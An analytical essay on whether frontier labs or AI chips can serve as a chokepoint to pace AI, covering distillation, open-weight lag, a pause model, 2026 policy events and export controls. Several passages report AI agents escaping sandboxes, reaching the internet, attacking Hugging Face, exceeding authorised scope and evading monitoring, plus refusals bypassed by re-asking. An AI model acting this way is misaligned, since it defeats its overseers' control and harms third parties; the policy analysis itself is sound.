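Guarding weights is the task over which a lab has the most control, but it is hard. In autumn 2026, OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents attack its model training environment. The agents escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new paths to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws they found. Still, paths like these could also be used to move weights out of the environment.

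Labs have less control over distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output, because they sell that output. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's output. Google has made similar complaints, and Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that one party prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times to find out how it reasons.

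Distillation needs far less data than ordinary training, which uses trillions of tokens. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 to smaller models, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. The results depend heavily on the size of the model being trained. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition. A version of Alibaba's Qwen model with 32 billion weights, trained on R1's answers, scored 72.6 per cent, but one with 1.5 billion weights scored only 28.9 per cent.

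These figures come from narrow tests, and Epoch AI is cautious about what they mean for general ability. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces a tenfold disadvantage several-fold but does not eliminate it. A developer that wants a good reasoning model probably still has to train it by trial and error, which takes compute and a large number of well-made problems with answers that can be scored.

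A lab could stop rivals from distilling its best model by keeping it for itself or for a few chosen customers. The lab would lose a lot of revenue, and rivals could still train on the answers they already have.

The leading labs have no say over open-weight releases by others, which depend on a handful of companies whose policies change. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay calling open-source AI "the path forward", but Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. Baidu moved the other way after DeepSeek published R1's weights. If the Chinese developers all stopped releasing weights for commercial reasons, most of this route would close without any lab or government having exercised control over it.

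So the labs are not a chokepoint for existing capabilities, which others can reach without them. Whether they are a chokepoint for capabilities that do not exist yet depends on how soon others could take their place.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

Open-weight models are the easiest followers to measure because anyone can test them. Epoch AI found that, from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model available on a given day would last have matched the best model of any kind four months earlier, on average. The lag was three months in an earlier comparison covering January 2023 to October 2025.

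Epoch AI defined "level" generously. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from resampled test results, and counted an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead at least 5 per cent of the time. When it required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. Epoch AI also says its estimate may be too low, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public ones, and since the leading labs do not always release their most capable models.

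What a pause would achieve also depends on how long open models would take to match today's best closed model. A four-month lag measures something else, the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched. Epoch AI's scores allow a rough estimate of the catch-up time. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, and the best score rose from 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) to 159 in April 2026 (GPT-5.5 Pro), or about 1.1 points a month. At that rate, a developer 8 points behind would need about seven months to match today's best.

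The UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyberattacks, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. In attacks on simulated networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older.

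AISI trusts the simulated attacks less because it has fewer of them, and its results don't cover other abilities. It also warns against assuming the narrower gap will last. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has seen, and the open-weight models in its comparison had not yet had time to match them.

Later results fit that warning. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 scored highest among open-weight models on cyber tests in October, but it only matched what the best closed models had scored six to seven months earlier. The gap may have widened again, or it may only look wider because Epoch AI and AISI used different tests.

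Even for a single model, estimates of the lag can differ widely. The developer yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, puts GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind on a popular index of general ability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rates its overall ability as comparable to that of GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. CAISI also rates GLM-5.2 as significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, although it matches Opus 4.6.

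| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, general ability | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, long simulated attacks | Nearly 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |

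Every estimate in the table is under eight months. Countries with highly enriched uranium kept their lead far longer, since even a country with stolen plans needed years to build the enrichment plants.

### What a pause buys

The rule that a joint pause gains at most as much time as the group's lead holds only if the first capable developer outside the group can continue without the group's work. If that developer depends on the group's work, it slows down when the group stops, and the delay can be longer than the lead.

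Suppose that a group of labs pauses for P months and leads the best outsider by L months. During the first L months, the outsider can catch up at its usual speed, because the group's papers and models are still there to learn from. After that it has nobody to follow. Let d be the share of its normal progress that came from the leaders' new work. From then on it moves at only 1 − d times its usual speed. If P is longer than L, the world's frontier at the end of the pause is late by

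delay = L + d × (P − L)

If the pause is shorter than the lead, the leaders resume before anyone has passed them, and the delay is simply P.

If all the leading American labs paused for a year while the best Chinese developer was four months behind, the delay to the frontier would depend on how much that developer relied on them. If it needed nothing from them, it would catch up in four months and then advance at the old speed, so the frontier would be delayed by four months. If half its progress came from the Americans, it would make only four months' progress in the eight months after catching up, and the delay would be eight months. If it could only copy, the delay would be the full year.

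The leaders could gain more by also taking their existing models off the market. An outsider that depended on them for half its progress would then slow down immediately. It would need eight months to catch up and would make only two months' worth of progress beyond that by the end of the year, for a delay of ten months.

Nobody has measured d, the degree to which followers depend on the leaders, but it is probably well above zero and well below one. Epoch AI observes that OpenAI and Google developed many of the most notable innovations, including the transformer and reasoning models, which suggests that followers depend on them a good deal. But MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would be odd if they only copied. DeepSeek has also published its own efficient methods, which the leaders can use too.

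The model favors outsiders by assuming that a company able to match the previous generation's best AI system can also push beyond it, which may take far more chips than the company has. But it leaves out the possibility that a government would heavily fund a rival as soon as the leaders stopped.

A single lab that pauses gains much less, because the leading American companies are so close together.

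### The pauses and agreements of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing many AI agents in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. War on the Rocks reports that the agents set up an unsanctioned message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Later that month it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

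While OpenAI paused training, its rivals continued to introduce new models. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and 9to5Google reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model, on 30 September. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after a pause of less than a month. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but earlier press reports date it to 20 September, which would make the pause shorter than two weeks.

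Since competitors were about level with OpenAI, the model above predicts that a pause by OpenAI alone would hardly delay the frontier, and there is no sign that it did. But this is a weak test of pacing, because OpenAI stopped to repair its defences, not to slow anyone down, and Anthropic and Google must have begun work on their new models long before the pause.

The episode is better evidence about how much outsiders can observe. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce it until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had agreed to pause for as long as OpenAI did would have needed another way to learn that training had resumed. The evaluators from METR and Redwood Research who had worked inside the company found, among other weaknesses, that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions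 from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched every such flaw in its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, citing the Hugging Face attack and the growing use of AI to build its own successors. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he fears that agents acting against their operators' wishes could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage within six to twelve months. He proposed that labs give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

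The embedded evaluators address the problem of observation, but the other steps are harder. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

He also wants to keep China from overtaking the democracies while they slow down, by limiting chip exports, protecting models better against theft and acting against unauthorised distillation. Each measure narrows one route in the tree, but none restricts open-weight releases, and a Chinese company can publish a model whatever Washington and the American labs decide.

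Amodei hopes for "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels. The measured lags suggest that the American labs could gain about half a year by themselves, or perhaps most of a year if followers depend on them heavily. To gain two years, they would need the Chinese developers to slow down as well. His plan therefore cannot work without the last of its three steps.

Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, the head of xAI, backed the call but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Governments were less receptive. Alberto quotes President Trump's answer, "whoever wins AI wins", and reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to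 hold back China.

The US government made two smaller agreements in September, neither of which limits how fast anyone may improve a model. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord, which the Associated Press describes as a promise by the companies to police themselves. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but nobody can enforce it in court.

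An earlier White House arrangement has the same gap as Amodei's measures. It provides for voluntary cyber-risk reviews of certain closed frontier models but reportedly leaves out open-source ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Since October, Anthropic has been the only leading lab to slow down, putting off training its next model for at least six weeks. That delay is shorter than most estimates of the lead over open-weight models, but long enough for an American rival to pass Anthropic. In November, Amodei followed with principles for legislation and a list of Anthropic's voluntary steps. He argues that such steps spread to other companies. Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then take more interest in that practice.

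The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is unconvinced. He accepts that the trick with recruits works but thinks that Anthropic, by racing to build ever stronger models, induces others to race too. He adds that a company can set an example of good practice from second place. If he's right, the leading labs' advantage is partly a cause of the speed they now want to reduce. The pause model omits this effect, which could make the gain from a joint slowdown larger than the lags suggest, since followers racing to keep up might ease off.

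### Whether the labs are still the best place to slow AI

Supporters of slowing the labs can point out that the strongest models come from a few known companies, most of them subject to American law. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain how labs develop and deploy frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Governments have no comparable way to constrain the unknown number of people who have downloaded a model. But some of those people learn from the leading labs, so slowing the labs affects them too.

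Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* takes the opposite view, that nobody can limit the capability for AI-assisted attacks to well-meaning users any longer. In the newsletter's reading, the security agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) admitted this when they urged organisations to prepare for such attacks.

There is good evidence for that view. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding and agentic tasks that took Anthropic's annual revenue above $65 billion.

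The models are also cheap, and their safeguards are weak. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again. The Decoder reports that when AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, its safeguards did not block any work on attacks.

This evidence shows that capabilities spread once somebody has them. It is much less clear that followers would reach new ones as soon without the leaders. Kimi K3 still trailed the best American models by a wide margin on the hardest cyber tasks, and The Decoder suggests that its reliance on distillation may be the reason. The newsletter Interconnects expects open models to remain in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. If so, followers don't set the pace, and slowing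 the leaders would matter. But this pattern comes from years in which the leaders kept advancing, and nobody has seen what followers do when the leaders stop.

The labs are not a chokepoint for capabilities that already exist, and a model like GLM-5.3 cannot be recalled. The leading American labs together are a weak chokepoint for new capabilities, and any one of them alone is barely one. If they all held back, they would delay new capabilities elsewhere by roughly half a year, or somewhat longer if the developers behind them depend on them.

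Whether a six-month lag is long enough to be useful depends on the task. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. Six months is a long time for patching software, though a hospital may take longer than a bank. It leaves little time to learn how to control a system more capable than its makers.

### A chokepoint in private hands

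The chokepoint in frontier AI gives power to company executives. An essay in War on the Rocks compares them to an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, his cabinet can declare him unfit, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while the heads of AI companies answer to investors. The essay cites a New Yorker profile in which a former colleague of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman says he doesn't think "Sam is the guy who should have his finger on the button".

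War on the Rocks acknowledges that the comparison is uneven. A missile kills people within the hour, while the harm from a model comes later, through what others do with it. But the objection doesn't depend on the comparison. If three companies could decide which capabilities the rest of the world gets and when, they would have great influence over everyone else's economy and security, even if they used it carefully.

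Amodei would let the government block dangerous releases, and an article in War on the Rocks also calls for regulation that binds every developer. Government control would give the decision to people whom voters can remove, but it would also concentrate power, because officials could threaten to block a release to win a dispute with a company. The Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop its objections to the use of its models for lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. Courts have since called that label unlawful.

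Splitting the authority among several bodies seems more promising than choosing the right body to hold it. Some nuclear-armed countries already require more than one person to agree to a launch. A similar rule for AI might require a lab, an independent evaluator and a public agency all to approve a risky release, with courts able to review a refusal. But most of the proposed checks apply to releases, so they would not cover a lab that trains a powerful model and uses it only internally. Outsiders would know of such a model only if evaluators were inside the lab and free to talk about it.

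Defenders of open-weight models propose a different remedy, having no chokepoint at all. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, and that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls that overstated, because a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. Publishing weights prevents a few companies from hoarding a capability, but it also makes the capability impossible to withdraw later. It is therefore a much better remedy for models that do little harm than for the models people feared enough to want a chokepoint.

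The labs' power may be limited while rivals are only months behind, but this may not last. Epoch AI points out that frontier companies can run more of the best models on their own research than followers can, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same. The measures that would make the labs a better chokepoint, such as tighter secrecy, fewer customers and no distillation, would also make their owners more powerful. Musk's version, in which companies continue their research but keep the results from the public, would have the strongest effect on both, because rivals would have the least to copy and a few executives would have capabilities that nobody else could use or inspect.

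## Whether AI chips are a better chokepoint than the labs

Chips are probably the closest equivalent in AI to the fissile material in a bomb. A developer that copies a frontier lab's methods still needs tens of thousands of specialised chips to use them. Methods spread within months, but an advanced chip factory takes years to build, and very few companies know how to run one.

### From lithography machine to data centre

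An AI chip, or accelerator, does enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia and most other designers own no factories, so they send their plans to a foundry, where lithography machines use light to project the circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Packaging then joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which must sit right beside it to supply data fast enough. Cloud companies install the finished chips in data centres by the thousand.

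Most of the shares below come from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, with newer information from Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026).

| Step | Main suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | All |
| Fabrication of advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) | TSMC makes almost all |
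| Packaging for AI chips | TSMC | Most, with no rival of similar scale |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | All, between the three |
| Chip design | Nvidia (United States) | Over 90% of data-centre GPUs in the early 2020s |
| Cloud computing outside China | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (United States) | Most |

The figure for Nvidia's share is dated, and it covers only GPUs, a type of chip first developed for computer graphics, so it leaves out the AI chips that Google designs for itself. Design is the easiest step for a newcomer to enter, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei all have their own AI chips.

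In the notation of the bomb's prerequisite tree, the supply chain looks like this:

AI chip = design AND fabrication AND packaging AND memory

fabrication = EUV machines OR older machines

EUV machines would be a cut set on their own if older machines couldn't also print fine patterns. The older machines do this by exposing the silicon several times, which takes longer and wastes more chips. A Chinese foundry made an advanced chip for Huawei's phones this way in 2023. So EUV machines fail the strict test that every route must need them, but they come close to passing for anyone who wants the best chips in large numbers.

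The firms in the table answer to several governments, so the United States can't control this chokepoint alone. Washington tightened its rules on chip-making equipment in October 2023, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch restrictions, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

Controlling the supply of new chips also does not restrict the use of existing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If ASML and TSMC closed tomorrow, the owners of those chips could keep training models for years.

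### The comparison with uranium

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest ingredient of AI to govern. Outsiders can detect large data centres, a chip's owner can keep others from using it, anyone can count chips and measure their speed, and few companies make them. Data and algorithms lack most of these properties.

A government could also control AI chips without restricting the chips in phones, laptops or cars. By the same paper's estimate, data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

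An appendix compares compute with uranium. Chip makers and AI developers turn silicon into models that may be harmless or dangerous, much as miners and enrichment plants turn ore into material for reactors or bombs. Both processes are slow, expensive and open to monitoring. Chips look like a better chokepoint than uranium in one respect, because some steps in the chip supply chain have only one manufacturer, while each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists has between six and 59.

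Sastry and colleagues acknowledge where the comparison between chips and uranium fails. Chips are not radioactive, so border guards can't find them with a radiation detector. Highly enriched uranium has few uses, while a capable model has many. A chip is also more like a centrifuge than like uranium, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant, because the material being processed is data.

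That last difference matters more than the appendix suggests. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and check whether any has gone missing. A data centre can break an agreement with every chip still in its place, simply by running a different program. Inspectors would therefore have to account for what the chips did as well as how many there were:

compute used = number of chips × speed × share of capacity used × time

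The analogy between chips and fissile material fails most seriously with model weights. Someone who has the plans for a bomb still needs fissile material, but someone who has a trained model's weights can skip the training and avoid needing nearly all the compute. Chips are therefore a possible chokepoint for training new models, but a poor one for running models that are already released.

Some dangerous models may never need much training compute. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, its protein-folding program, with fewer than 10²³ operations, which a hundred modern chips could perform in about a month. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute controls would either miss a harmful model trained with so little compute or have to cover a great deal of harmless research to catch it.

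### What inspectors could find today

Nuclear arms control gives some reason to think verification can work. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed how well inspectors and intelligence agencies had caught violations of three kinds of nuclear agreement. The strongest verification system for each kind had no known major failures. Earlier, weaker systems did worse. Iraq, for example, nearly developed a bomb while under inspection by the IAEA, which at first concentrated on the plants that governments declared. Governments then gave inspectors much broader powers.

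"No known major failures" covers only violations that were discovered, and Baker found only a few attempts at serious cheating. More usefully, he finds that every one of the strongest systems grew out of a weaker one. He therefore recommends starting with a limited scheme for AI chips that governments can extend quickly if they become more worried. He also wants engineers to develop ways of checking a chip's work without exposing its owner's secrets. With those preparations, he thinks, the obstacles would be no worse than ones that nuclear negotiators overcame. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which seems harder than disclosing where a data centre is. But Baker adds that governments are probably less willing to pay for verification in AI, because they give its dangers a lower priority.

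Researchers have since worked out in more detail what inspectors would do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six independent sources of evidence about how people use chips: functions built into the chips, taps on the cables between them, sensors that measure power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared training job to see whether it gives the declared result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a determined government might spend billions of dollars to defeat such checks. Many of the technical checks still need development, so inspectors today could count the chips in a data center far more reliably than they could determine what the chips were computing.

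Inspectors also need to know that the hall exists. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how large a data centre has to be before outsiders can spot it. They measured size in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd for so small a building |
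| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The limit of about 10,000 rests mainly on one study, in which a program searched satellite images for known data centres. It found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. With so few small sites in the sample, the exact limit is uncertain. Intelligence agencies can probably find smaller ones. Electricity records are of limited help because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency miners also draw a lot of power around the clock.

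All this assumes that nobody is hiding data centres. If a government disguises them or puts them underground, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Sales records provide a second check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have inspectors collect several years of these records from chip makers and distributors. Epoch AI has already traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, using public information alone. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If new chips went only to registered data centres, that number would stop growing.

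### How better algorithms shrink the target

Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations and that its developer wants to finish in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, but spends much of its time waiting for data and achieves 40 per cent of that:

chips needed = 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million) ≈ 160,000

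A data centre with 160,000 such chips uses at least 160 megawatts, and satellites could easily find it. But developers keep getting the same result with less compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the same model needs about 54,000 chips after one year and 18,000 after two. After two and a half years it needs only about 10,000, close to the point at which outsiders might overlook the building.

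Estimates of the rate differ. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the compute needed to match an early image-recognition program had halved every 16 months. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated a halving time of eight months for language models, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Amodei guessed in early 2025 that the gain had reached about fourfold a year, or a halving about every six months.

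Going from 160,000 chips to 10,000 takes four halvings, so the estimates translate easily into time:

| Estimate | Compute halves every | Chips after one year | Chips after two years | Time until 10,000 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 16 months | 95,000 | 57,000 | 5 years 4 months |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 14 months | 88,000 | 49,000 | 4 years 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 8 months | 57,000 | 20,000 | 2 years 8 months |
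| Amodei | 6 months | 40,000 | 10,000 | 2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5 months | 30,000 | 6,000 | 1 year 8 months |

Even at the slowest estimate, a treaty could rely on satellites alone for little more than five years. That period would be shorter if a violator were willing to train for a year instead of 90 days. The violator would then need only about 40,000 chips at the start, so two halvings would be enough, which would take 16 months at the central estimate.

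The estimates could also overstate the threat from small, hidden projects. Sastry and colleagues point out that researchers need compute to find better algorithms, and that some improvements may show up only in large experiments. A treaty that limited large experiments might therefore also slow the algorithmic progress that would otherwise weaken it.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes lowering the legal limit on training compute as algorithms improve, whenever tests show that a model has reached a given standard with less compute than before. That keeps the law up to date but makes it harder to enforce. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above limits of 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The lowest limit, in the draft treaty, is already far too low to enforce by satellite, because about 320 chips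 can do 10²⁴ operations in 90 days.

Spreading a training run over many small sites would make detection harder still. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues thought it technically infeasible to train large models on widely scattered gaming chips. Late that year Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on computers spread over three continents, using about 6 × 10²² operations. The run in the example is some 8,000 times larger, so distributed training is not a way around controls today, though it may become one.

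The leading labs also use better algorithms, but they have used the gains to train more capable models, not to reduce the number of chips they need. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute behind notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023. If that pace continued, the leading training run two years from now would take 16 times as many operations as the one in the example and would need 2.6 million of the same chips. By then, someone with 18,000 chips could match today's frontier model but would be far behind the new frontier.

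Chips therefore remain a chokepoint for staying ahead as long as more compute keeps producing better models, but they only temporarily limit who can reach any fixed level of ability. Staying ahead may be what matters to a government worried about its rivals' military strength. Chip controls help much less against a model that can design a pathogen, because that model is just as dangerous when it is two years out of date.

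### American controls on chips for China

The United States has tried to use the chokepoint since 7 October 2022, when it barred sales to China of the best AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The first rules covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China versions with a slower data link. A year after the first rules, the government dropped the data-link criterion. According to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023), the new limits covered a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, to stop buyers from getting around them by combining many small chips.

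In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence for exports of advanced chips to any country, with exemptions for 18 allies and caps for many others (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). It also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025).

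US policy on chip sales to China changed repeatedly. In April 2025 Washington began requiring licences even for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge (RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026)). Washington cleared the H20 again that summer, and in December President Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January 2026. Nvidia could ship China at most half as many H200s as it sold to American customers, a third party in the United States had to test the chips, and the US government took a 25 per cent tariff.

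The Chinese government then limited the trade too. By May, Washington had approved ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but they held back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Chinese officials reportedly feared that the chips had hidden vulnerabilities and wanted companies to buy from domestic makers. Nvidia still sold China $2.4 billion worth of chips from the H200's product family in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it said that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). By then about 600,000 H200s, nearly four times as many as the training run in the example needs, were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

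Chinese companies had also been getting compute by renting it. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against this. Suppliers now need a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. That amount equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit is strict, since 750 H100s running for 90 days could do only about a sixteenth of the training that Meta's Llama 3.1 took in 2024.

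Enforcement will depend on data centres knowing who their customers are. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that suppliers must ask and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The rule may also face a legal challenge. The Commerce Department now claims that its 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals, but it had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside export controls. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had also backed a bill to give it this power, apparently because it thought it did not already have it.

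Smugglers have supplied more chips, though nobody knows how many. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that they brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That many chips would be nearly enough for the training run in the example if one developer had them all in one place, which is unlikely.

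### Whether the controls widened the gap

Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million chips to China, about one in eighteen of the world total. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would have raised China's number by about half. These figures leave out rented chips and probably many smuggled ones, but China is still short of chips, and its factories have been slow to make up the difference. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported a few months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026. Most of these chips are slower than an H100.

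The best Chinese models trail the frontier by only about half a year, a smaller gap than China's shortage of chips would suggest. Distillation, published research and rented chips all help to explain this. A small gap is also to be expected if followers need less and less compute to match a given level of ability. Export controls may have more effect on how many customers Chinese companies can serve and how many experiments they can run, which test scores don't measure.

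Critics say the controls have sped up China's move toward not needing American chips. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese firms stepped up work on their own accelerators after 2022, and that American officials approved the H200 partly to slow this down. The timing fits the critics' claim, but Sastry and colleagues cite the reply that China was pursuing independence in chips long before the controls. The controls could still have sped up that effort, because a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has an obvious reason to buy from Huawei, and Huawei gains experience from each order.

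The H200 case is the best evidence so far about substitution, and it suggests that resuming sales will not reverse it. Beijing had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to a Georgetown University researcher quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The Chinese government evidently prefers a few years of scarcity to renewed dependence on a supplier that Washington can cut off. Farrell and Newman's objection, that a government weakens a chokepoint by using it, seems to apply here even after Washington allowed sales again.

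How long the chokepoint lasts will probably depend on lithography. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese state project had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen, but that it had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. If 2030 is right, China will have taken about eight years from the first American controls to replace the hardest item in the supply chain, and will need longer to make such machines in quantity.

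By that measure chips are a much better chokepoint than the labs, whose rivals need months to catch up. Enrichment technology held back most countries in the same way until the centrifuge made it cheaper. But an embargo on China leaves the American labs free to buy as many chips as they can pay for, so it limits who reaches the frontier first without slowing the frontier itself. To slow it, the governments along the supply chain would have to restrict their own companies as well, which none of them has tried so far.

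## Where the nuclear analogy misleads

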